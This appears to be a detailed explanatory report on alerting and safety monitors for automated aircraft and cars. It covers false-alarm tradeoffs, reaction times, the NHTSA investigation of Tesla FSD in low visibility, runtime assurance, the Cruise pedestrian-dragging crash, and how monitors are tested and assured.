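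This calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who hear them. In an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier that Gawron describes, 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms made the students check the automated systems more often but solve problems more slowly. One reason was that they handled disturbances one at a time, so a false alarm could delay their work on a real fault. The experiment does not show how many false alarms it takes before people stop responding.

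Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected fewer failures of the automation when it was more reliable. In a related experiment, people noticed 70% of malfunctions when they did an engine-monitoring task by hand alongside other work, but less than 40% when automation did the task and they only supervised. Pilots did better, but still noticed less than 60%. Users of a monitor that rarely raises false alarms may therefore be poorly prepared for the faults it misses.

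### The case for graded alerts

With a single kind of alarm, designers have to choose between many interruptions and many missed faults. Graded alerts ease this tradeoff by using a quiet message for weak evidence of a fault and a loud warning for strong evidence.

Suppose the monitor above adds a second, independent check, which confirms 90% of real faults but only 1% of false alarms. The system sounds a loud warning if the second check agrees, and otherwise shows a quiet message. In 100,000 hours it would produce, on average:

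| Alert | Real | False | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud warning | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Quiet message | 0.1 | 99 | 0.1% |

The pilot now hears roughly two loud warnings per 100,000 hours instead of 101, and nearly half of them signal a real fault. But one real fault in ten produces only a quiet message, which a busy pilot may not see. The system can reduce this risk by making the alert louder if the problem lasts or gets worse.

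Even a quiet alert can help. In the 1968 study, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and they missed fewer when they had a caution light.

Shively and colleagues suggest a "working agreement" that sets in advance when the automation should notify its operator. For example, the automation might propose a new route only if it would reduce cost or risk by more than a set amount, so that it does not interrupt the pilot every time the wind shifts slightly. These agreements can also assign small corrections to the automation, which reduces interruptions but also gives the pilot fewer signs that something is changing.

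### How much warning people need

The time between an alert and the last moment for action has to cover noticing the alert, understanding it and responding. The experiments in Gawron's review show how widely these times vary. Beringer and Harris (1997) gave 24 pilots, with between 290 and 10,000 hours of experience, four kinds of malfunction in a simulator. They recorded how long each pilot took to recognise the problem or first respond:

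| Malfunction | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Nose-down runaway | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| Pitch drifts at 0.2 degrees per second | 0.3 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |

A drift of 0.2 degrees per second adds up to nearly 15 degrees in 73.7 seconds. The average times in the 1968 study were shorter. Without a caution light, pilots took about 7 seconds to detect a slow drift and 16 seconds to detect an autopilot that had stopped controlling.

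An alert can help a person notice a problem sooner, but they still have to understand it and act. When a sensor unit on a Qantas A330 failed in December 2008, the crew had a new procedure for that fault and still took 28 seconds to switch the unit off. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, full thrust came nine seconds after the stall warning, too late to prevent the stall.

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and needs 90 metres to brake to a halt on a wet road. It will travel 150 metres before stopping if the driver starts braking two seconds after an alert, and 300 metres if the driver takes seven seconds. In fog that limits visibility to 100 metres, a driver who sees a stopped vehicle as soon as it becomes visible has a third of a second to start braking. The alert therefore has to come before the obstacle is visible, while the car is entering the fog. The simulator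 times come from pilots, many of whom had no alert, so we can't use them to predict how fast a particular driver will react. They do show that designers should plan for slow responses as well as average ones.

### When automation hides a growing problem

An autopilot can also correct for a fault so well that nobody notices it. Suppose fuel leaks from one wing, and the aircraft tends to roll towards the heavier side. To keep the wings level, the autopilot deflects the ailerons, the surfaces that control roll, another half a degree every minute. If its limit is 10 degrees, the wings stay level for 20 minutes. After that, the autopilot can't correct any further, and the pilot suddenly has to control an aircraft that is badly out of balance.

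A monitor that checks only whether the wings are level would find nothing wrong throughout those 20 minutes. The automation should also monitor how much aileron it is using to keep them level. An alert at 4 degrees of aileron would come after eight minutes and leave the pilot 12 to find the leak. Correcting for gusts also takes aileron, so the monitor should average the aileron angle over a minute or so.

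Flight 1951 is an example of this problem. The autopilot kept the aircraft on its path to the runway while the speed fell. Each of its actions was normal, but the combination of idle thrust, a rising nose and falling speed was a reason to alert the crew much earlier.

A pilot flying by hand might have felt the growing effort. In several experiments, Kessel and Wickens found that people detected failures faster and more accurately when controlling a system than when watching it. They suspected that the feel of the controls made the difference, but removing the joystick's resistance did not make people worse at detecting failures. But in a more realistic simulation with 15 professional pilots, Ephrath and Curry found that pilots missed failures only on the axis they were controlling by hand. Gawron favours Rouse's suggestion that manual control helps if it provides useful cues and leaves enough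 attention to use them. Returning control to the pilot now and then may therefore not help, and it is safer for the automation to report its own effort.

### What crew teamwork adds

Airline crews train to raise problems with one another in a structured way, called crew resource management. Alves and colleagues trace it to the crash of United Airlines flight 173 in 1978, and argue that a machine that replaces one of the pilots has to take part in it. They list these tasks for the machine:

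- question a doubtful command or action
- give a reason for anything it does that the pilot did not command
- show its current mode or role for as long as it lasts
- resolve differences when the machine and the pilot have different versions of a procedure

Shively and colleagues describe "verbalize, verify, monitor", a method that crews already use to question actions. A pilot says what they are about to do, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. If one pilot hears a clearance to descend to 27,000 feet and the other hears 26,000, saying the number aloud before selecting it exposes the difference. An automated co-pilot could announce "descending to 26,000" and wait for confirmation, or ask about an altitude that does not match the clearance it received.

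In the communication model that crews learn, the other person must receive a message and give feedback. If an alert gets no response, the automation should therefore try another way of reaching the pilot. Human crews do this by changing their tone of voice, using a standard phrase or touching a colleague's shoulder. Shively and colleagues leave open what the machine's equivalent of that touch would be.

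A pilot who has already misunderstood the situation is harder to persuade. Alves and colleagues point out that research on explainable AI usually treats the person as a "blank slate" who only needs to learn how the system reached its recommendation. In many crashes, the pilot flying held to a wrong assessment despite strong evidence against it and colleagues' attempts to correct it. Their example is Air India flight 855, which crashed in 1978.

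An emergency may leave no time to introduce a completely different account of what is happening, so Alves and colleagues want the system to keep the pilot informed of its assessment of the flight throughout. The system may also need to infer what the pilot believes so that it can present the evidence against that belief. For example, a pilot who mistakes the shaking of a stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed would learn more from "descending at 10,000 feet per minute with the nose up" than from hearing "stall" again.

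The machine can also be wrong about the situation. Alves and colleagues would let the pilot override it and record the disagreement, and engineers could later use that record to improve the system. A disagreement may have a simple cause, such as an airline manual that changed after the pilot's last briefing. The machine should then point out the change, particularly if it affects safety.

Both NASA papers mostly propose designs without testing them. Alves and colleagues think only simulation, experiment and experience can show whether pilots and machines have a productive dialogue. A monitor can check simpler rules, such as the rule that at every moment either the pilot or the machine has accepted responsibility for flying.

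### The investigation of Tesla's camera warnings

US investigators are examining many of these questions in a system already on the road, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. FSD relies on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility was degrading the cameras' performance.

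On 17 October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 cars. By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, where the system didn't detect the problem or gave too little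 warning. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

These are the regulator's observations from individual crashes. It has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. It describes the "alleged defect" as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, and says the data "raise concerns" about both the original software and a later version.

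Tesla began developing the later version on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time, but not that it would have prevented them. NHTSA believes there may be more crashes than Tesla reported, because gaps in Tesla's data and labels kept the company from identifying them consistently.

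FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary. NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation says Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. That claim does not cover fog or dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defending the removal of radar by arguing that the cameras had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Jalopnik objects that low-visibility conditions have little effect on radar.

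In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, sent on 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked why Tesla made the change and what studies it did on drivers' ability to recognise the need to intervene. In a graded system, a quieter alert can be reasonable if most of the loud ones were false. The published documents do not show how often this alert was right or how many drivers noticed the yellow version, so we can't tell from them whether the change was reasonable.

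Another request covers changes meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. The agency asks for the numbers of correct and false detections and of missed ones, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed. It also asks for four time intervals:

- from when the fog, glare or dust first comes into view to when the system recognises it
- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage
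- from first detection to an alert
- from the alert to disengagement

These intervals determine how much time the driver has left. At 108 km/h, the car travels 30 metres in every second before the alert. An alert immediately before a crash leaves the driver less time than the seven seconds that pilots took, on average, to notice a slow drift.

The driver's expectations matter too. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene. It asks Tesla whether a series of public statements match what the system can do, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA also lists a statement on Tesla's website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous, but notes that this statement is in a footnote in smaller print.

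Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one on false detections, but not for those about the yellow alert and the time intervals. An October 2026 timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists no recall or other decision in this investigation after the March upgrade.

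### When many cars ask for help at once

A well-timed call-out still fails if nobody is free to respond. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across parts of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis sent remote staff more requests to confirm how to proceed at dark signals than the staff could promptly answer.

Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each take two minutes to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute. If a power cut raises this to 15, the queue grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Even if requests then return to the normal rate, the staff need another half hour to clear the queue.

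The staffing would be more than enough if cars needed help independently of one another, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing the same answer at once. A fleet operator could plan for this by grouping the requests, so that one person can confirm that the signals in a district are dark and send the answer to every car there. Each car would still have to check its own junction for traffic and pedestrians.

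## What should automation do until a human responds?

While a car waits for an answer from busy remote staff, or a pilot works out what an alert means, the automation still has to control the vehicle. It has five main options, and each assumes something different about the time available and about what still works:

| Fallback | What it assumes about time | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | A human can take control within seconds | The human, the controls and the main instruments |
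| Hold a simple state, such as constant pitch and thrust | The state stays safe for as long as the human needs | The few sensors and controls that hold it |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The switch comes early enough for a full recovery | The monitor, its sensors, and the brakes or control surfaces |
| Continue with reduced limits | No danger will arise faster than the weakened system can handle | Everything outside the known fault |
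| Stop | There is room to stop, and the vehicle can safely stay there | The brakes |

An airliner can't stop in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that an aeroplane can instead circle in a clear area, and that a spacecraft can stay in an orbit that avoids other objects. The aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs low, so circling gains time but doesn't solve the problem.

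One vehicle can combine several of these fallbacks. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a parcel-delivery system and its trials on a model car and on a full-size vehicle on a test track. A monitor calculates a zone around the vehicle from its speed and steering angle, and looks for obstacles in the zone with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The vehicle brakes to a halt if the monitor finds an obstacle there or if the camera image is not sharp enough.

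The vehicle has five driving modes, which also settle who is responsible:

| Mode | Who is responsible for driving |
|---|---|
| Full automation | The automation |
| Limited automation, for example at lower speed | The automation and the remote driver together |
| Remote manual driving | The remote driver |
| Manual driving from inside the vehicle | The driver on board |
| Emergency stop | The human safety driver |

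Limited automation uses a smaller safety zone. This makes sense at lower speed, because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The smaller zone could let the vehicle creep past an obstacle that would otherwise block it, but it leaves less room for error, so only the human can request limited automation. Only the human can release the emergency brake, as well. This prevents the automation from driving off after a wrong diagnosis, but it leaves the vehicle blocking the road while the remote driver is busy.

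### Switching to a simpler controller in time

Runtime assurance is a method for switching controllers before it is too late. It combines a complex main controller, which may be a neural network or a person, with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. It works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the vehicle within its safety limits if the vehicle followed that command until the next check.
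3. If it could, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor switches to the backup, which brings the vehicle to a state where it can safely remain.
5. The main controller gets control back when a release condition is met, or when a human allows it.

The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind that prevents collisions with the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him and his instructor radioed him three times, but he could not respond. The system rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

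The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches its limit. Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h comes up behind a lorry travelling at 36 km/h. The gap closes at 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and it takes half a second for the monitor to detect the danger and for the brakes to act:

| Part of the gap | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
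| Closed during the delay | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| Closed while the car slows to the lorry's speed | 20² / (2 × 5) | 40 m |
| Smallest acceptable gap | chosen by the designers | 5 m |
| Gap at which the monitor must switch | | 55 m |

If the monitor waited until the gap was 45 metres, the car would hit the lorry at a closing speed of about 25 km/h. At 30 metres the car has not yet hit anything, but the backup can no longer prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states in which no rule is broken from the smaller set of safe states, from which the backup can still obey every rule.

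The 55-metre distance also depends on the design assumption that the lorry keeps its speed. If the lorry might brake as hard as the car, the monitor has to switch at 100 metres, but it will then interrupt the main controller much more often, usually when the lorry was not going to brake.

People may stop using a system that interrupts them too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the F-16 system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The student's dive averaged more than 900 feet per second, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to over 1,300 feet of altitude.

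If the backup hands control back as soon as the gap exceeds 55 metres, the main controller may speed up again, and the car will alternate between braking and accelerating. A latched system avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the car meets a separate release condition, such as a gap of 80 metres. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The main advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers need to prove only that the monitor and the backup are safe. That proof does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it after every update. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller. The proof also relies on a model of the vehicle, so it no longer holds if ice makes the braking distance longer than it is in the model.

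### When the monitor reads the same faulty sensor

Suppose the car's radar has a fault and overstates every distance by 30 metres, and both the main controller and the monitor use it. The monitor switches when the radar shows 55 metres, but the true gap is then only 25. The car covers 10 of those metres during the delay and hits the lorry with a closing speed of about 57 km/h, even though the monitor and the backup have both worked as specified in their proof.

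A separate sensor for the monitor, such as a lidar, would prevent this crash. The monitor could switch when either sensor shows 55 metres. But the car would then also brake whenever either sensor gave a falsely short distance, which is dangerous if another vehicle is close behind.

False data can also trigger a backup that nobody needs, as when the A330's stall protection pushed the nose down on Qantas flight 72. The F-16 system could do more harm. It uses the inertial navigation system to determine which way is up, so if the navigation system failed, the F-16 system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers made "do no harm" its first requirement, ahead of preventing collisions. The system checks the equipment it relies on and does not start a recovery if any of it has failed.

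This rule is reasonable when a conscious pilot can avoid the ground without help, but it leaves an unconscious pilot with no protection. Automation that replaces a second pilot has the same problem when the only human on the flight deck is busy.

### The "never give up" proposal

Alves and colleagues propose that flight automation should have a "never give up" mode, in which it keeps flying in conditions that nobody has certified it for or could certify it for. Their first example is the loss of airspeed readings on Air France flight 447. The automation could offer to hold pitch and thrust constant while the pilot looks for the cause.

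They think the automation might do slightly better than that by combining the last good air data with the current ground speed. For example, if the true airspeed was 460 knots and the ground speed 440 when the probes froze, the aircraft had a 20-knot headwind. If the ground speed later falls to 425 knots on the same heading, the airspeed is probably about 445. But if the headwind has grown by 15 knots, the airspeed has not changed. The estimate gets less reliable every minute, which is one reason nobody could certify it as safe.

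Holding pitch and thrust also works only if the aircraft is flying normally when the hold begins. In a stall, it would keep the aircraft stalled. The automation therefore has to offer the hold within seconds of losing the airspeed reading, before anyone has pulled the nose up.

The second example is United Airlines flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic systems in 1989. The pilots steered by giving the engines different amounts of thrust. An adaptive controller, which adjusts to how a damaged aircraft responds, could do the same, but again without a certificate that it was safe.

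Alves and colleagues want certification rules to allow for such situations, and they want air traffic control to treat an aircraft in this mode as if its pilot had declared an emergency. The automation's goal should also change from completing the planned flight to landing as soon as possible.

They worry that developers might use the mode as an excuse to leave it difficult situations that their normal system should be fully certified to handle. They also worry that the automation might enter the mode unnecessarily, replacing a working certified controller with an uncertified one.

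To address the second worry, they propose an independent monitor that continuously compares the flight with a model of safe flight. They consider this monitor necessary for any highly automated aircraft, so the new mode would not require an extra one. The model would have a general part, which international bodies or safety authorities could maintain, and a part for each type of aircraft. It would be simpler than the software that flies the aircraft, so it would be easier to validate. An alarm from the monitor would require prompt action. Only the human could override it, and if it persisted, the crew and the machine would have to discuss the problem or use the emergency mode.

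The monitor makes an unjustified switch easier to detect, but it also depends on sensors. A model of safe flight surely includes a minimum airspeed. If ice has blocked all the pitot probes, the monitor needs an airspeed from another source, such as the calculation from lift, or it will be wrong along with the system it monitors.

Alves and colleagues give no comparable answer to the first worry. Regulators could perhaps limit how often the certified system may give up, counting every use of the emergency mode. Such a limit would be hard to meet, because safety analyses often assume that a critical function is needed for only a few minutes, for example during landing. If a function fails once in 10 million hours, the chance that it fails is 1 in 200 million during a three-minute landing, but 1 in a million during a ten-hour flight.

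Nobody has yet tested the proposal as a whole. The strongest argument for it is that the alternative, disconnecting when the pilot has no hand free, is not certified as safe either.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A fallback can also do harm when the automation misjudges what happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

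Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent:

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registers a side impact |
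| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins, because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a mode for degraded driving |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

According to Exponent, the taxi could have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The dragging was a separate failure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software either pulled over or stayed put after a collision, depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. It registered this collision as a side impact, so it pulled over.

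Three errors led to that choice, according to Exponent's findings as reported in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had little to gain by pulling over even if the diagnosis had been right.

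The software worked out the type of collision from the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. At that distance, the taxi's body hid much of the woman from its lidar. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them as part of a person. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. As at Three Mile Island, the evidence was available but did not lead to the right conclusion.

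A plausibility check on the taxi's diagnosis, a side impact with another vehicle, could have helped. The taxi had tracked a pedestrian until losing them a fraction of a second before the impact, and it had braked for an object that its designers presumed might be a person. A side impact with another vehicle would not explain any of this. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

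The software never recognised that someone was trapped, but a check that did not depend on the software's diagnosis limited the harm. It detected wheel slip, which showed that the taxi was not moving as commanded, and the response ended the manoeuvre. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. However, the process was slow. The taxi took five seconds to reach its final stop after the first wheel spin, partly because the degraded mode slows the car gradually.

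### Choosing a fallback when the diagnosis may be wrong

The car industry calls the state the taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest possible level. The taxi had already stopped, and staying where it was would have been much safer.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the taxi would not have dragged the pedestrian at all if it had waited for remote staff to confirm that it could move. The staff connected within five seconds, but by then the taxi had been moving for up to three seconds. One later recalled seeing it already pulling over.

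Cruise had some reason to want its cars out of the way, because the city had criticised it for taxis that stopped and blocked traffic or emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. But moving a car with a person underneath does far more harm than briefly blocking a lane. If it does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute, waiting is better whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds one in 1,000. The chance is far higher than that after a collision in which a tracked pedestrian has just disappeared.

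Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that with the update the taxi would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean one such collision every two and a half months to two years. The crash was the first to injure a pedestrian in just over five million miles of driving, according to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

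Staying put can be the wrong choice too. A car that stops on a railway crossing after a collision has to move before a train comes, even if someone may be underneath. Designers can make waiting the default and list the few places where moving is safer, but the car then has to determine its location correctly, which the Cruise taxi also failed to do.

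## How can the checks themselves be shown to work, and what do regulators require?

Monitors are hard to test because the faults they have to catch are rare. Engineers have few real examples, and the faults they invent may not resemble the ones that occur. Testing the Cruise taxi posed the same problem. In its accident, another car threw a pedestrian under the taxi's wheels, and Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this.

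Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and each of 500 aircraft carries one and flies ten hours a day. The fleet would have about 18 sensor failures a year. A monitor that misses one failure in 20 would still have a 40% chance of catching all 18, so a year of perfect results would hardly distinguish it from a monitor that misses one in 1,000.

### Injected faults, recordings and silent operation

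Engineers can test a monitor by deliberately creating faults, which is called fault injection. They freeze a reading, add an offset or delay a message, in simulation or in the real equipment, and check whether the monitor responds in time. This gives them thousands of trials, including some that would be too dangerous in flight.

The results of fault-injection tests depend on which faults the testers choose. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a safety analysis first lists the faults a system must survive, known as the fault model, and that tests then show whether it survives them. Schiaparelli's software would probably have passed a test that injected the expected 15-millisecond saturation flag, but the real flag lasted about a second.

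Varying the injected faults systematically makes the test depend less on one expectation of how a sensor will fail. On Qantas flight 72, the flaw appeared only if a second false spike was in progress 1.2 seconds after the first began. If engineers had injected pairs of half-second spikes, starting 0.1 to 3 seconds apart in steps of 0.1 seconds, about five of the 30 runs would have triggered the flaw.

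In a replay test, engineers feed recordings of real incidents to the monitor and note when it raises an alert. The noise and the order of events are real, which makes replay a good test of whether a new altimeter check would have caught the −8-foot readings on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. But the recording doesn't change in response to the alert, so replay cannot show what the aircraft or the crew would have done next. Replay is also weak evidence if engineers designed the check after studying the same accident. They can test the check more fairly by setting some recordings aside until the design is finished.

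A new monitor can also run silently on vehicles in normal service. It receives live data and records the alerts it would have raised, but it controls nothing and alerts nobody. This is the best of the three methods for counting false alarms because the monitor is exposed to real weather, dirt and vibration. The fleet of 500 aircraft flies 5,000 hours a day, so after 60 days without a false alarm, engineers could claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 100,000 hours. But the same fleet would take 164 years to produce 3,000 real sensor failures. Silent operation also doesn't show how pilots would respond to the alerts, and engineers learn of a missed fault only if something else reveals it.

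### What a perfect test record is worth

Suppose a monitor catches every fault in 3,000 trials. If its true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of it catching all 3,000 would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. After n trials without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate at the same confidence is about 3/n.

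This holds only if the trials are independent and representative. Suppose engineers made the 3,000 trials by replaying each of 30 recorded faults with 100 small variations. If the monitor always responds the same way to every variation of a fault, they have in effect run only 30 trials, which is enough to show only that the miss rate is below about 1 in 10. Or suppose 10% of real faults are of kinds missing from the trials, and the monitor misses half of those. Its true miss rate is then at least 5%, 50 times the claimed limit.

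A single miss in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630. If engineers then correct the monitor, the new version needs its own trials, since the correction may have introduced another fault.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider a valid test at the level of 1 in 1,000 feasible but very demanding. Engineers have to draw the trials at random from the conditions the system will meet, in the proportions in which it will meet them. The test equipment has to reproduce those conditions accurately, and the engineers need a reliable way to judge whether each trial passed.

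Testing alone cannot demonstrate the reliability that airliners need. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another n hours without failing is only about even. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to test the system without a failure for about 115,000 years, or for more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

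The same test supports a stronger claim when engineers know the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. So 10,000 hours of testing could support the first 100,000 hours of service, and the record from that service could support the next period. Early users carry more risk than later ones. Koopman has criticised this approach where it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it where engineers have good reasons for their initial confidence. Such reasons are much easier to find for a range check that engineers can read in full than for a neural network with millions of weights.

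### When the sensor and its monitor fail together

Designers need to know how often a sensor will fail undetected, which depends on both the sensor's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate. If the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected failure in 100 million hours. The multiplication is valid only if the causes of sensor failures never affect the monitor.

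Suppose 1% of sensor failures also blind the monitor, for example because both use the same power supply. The monitor misses all of those, and 0.1% of the rest, so it misses about 1.1% in total:

| Sensor failures that also blind the monitor | Monitor's miss rate for the others | One undetected failure in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 100 million hours |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.1 million hours |
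| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 50 million hours |

The shared cause makes undetected failures about eleven times as frequent. Making the monitor ten times better then hardly helps, but removing nine-tenths of the shared failures cuts undetected failures by a factor of more than five. In this case, designers should separate the monitor from the sensor before they refine the monitor's algorithm.

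Tests are unlikely to reveal a cause that makes several sensors fail together. Freezing one vane in software leaves the others working, but the aircraft that crashed near Perpignan had two frozen at once. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers have no feasible way to validate the assumption that failures are independent, though they can gain modest confidence in it and look for signs that it is false.

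Engineers can look for such signs by challenging the safety case on paper. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ask engineers to list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false or poorly supported, and to answer each one. For the claim of one undetected failure in 100 million hours, a defeater might be that ice could block both the sensor and the probe that the monitor compares it with. The method depends on someone thinking of the ice, but it shows the assumption to reviewers, who would otherwise see only the final number.

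### Is a simple monitor easier to assure?

The main argument for monitors is that they can be much simpler than the systems they check. Civil aviation grades development work by assurance level, from A, the strictest, to E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which a simple monitor meets level A and the complex function it checks meets only level C. Engineers apply the strictest methods to a small piece of software, the monitor, which disconnects the complex function or marks its output invalid when something goes wrong. This suits functions the aircraft can safely lose.

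The argument is strongest when engineers can write down exactly what the monitor has to check. Goodloe's example is an autopilot based on machine learning that must keep the aircraft inside a geofence, a set boundary in the airspace. Software can continuously compare the aircraft's position with the boundary. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, conventional navigation software detects a violation and conventional guidance software takes over, so the safety case does not depend on the learned part.

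But as Goodloe points out, nobody can write an equally exact rule for whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. The same is true of a pedestrian. If a car's perception system fails to detect someone on the road, a monitor that checks the planned path against the system's list of objects will find the path clear and approve it. To catch the mistake, the monitor needs its own perception system, and Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

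Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so they raise the same assurance problem as the functions they monitor. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their work on operating conditions because each would need its own training, assurance and operational design domain. Fenn and colleagues say that current aviation practice would require a level A monitor to detect every failure of a learned function under all operating conditions. They are unsure whether this is feasible, and it is also unclear how to show that the learned function meets even level C. They think a monitor that has to weigh uncertain evidence before switching to a backup could be at least as hard to assure as the function it monitors.

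Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this objection. They say engineers must choose between simple monitors, which they can assure but which respond crudely, and more capable monitors that they cannot assure. Automatic emergency braking shows the limits of simple monitors. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

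They propose using both kinds in layers, as nuclear power stations do with separate systems for control, for keeping the plant within safe limits, and for emergency shutdown. In a car, the main AI system would drive, a second AI system would watch for danger, and conventional emergency braking would be the last resort. The second system would have its own perception software and perhaps its own sensors. Its task could be easier, because it would only need to detect an object and work out how much room to leave around it, without identifying it.

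The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona shows why it could help to track objects without classifying them. The car's sensors detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never correctly predicted her path.

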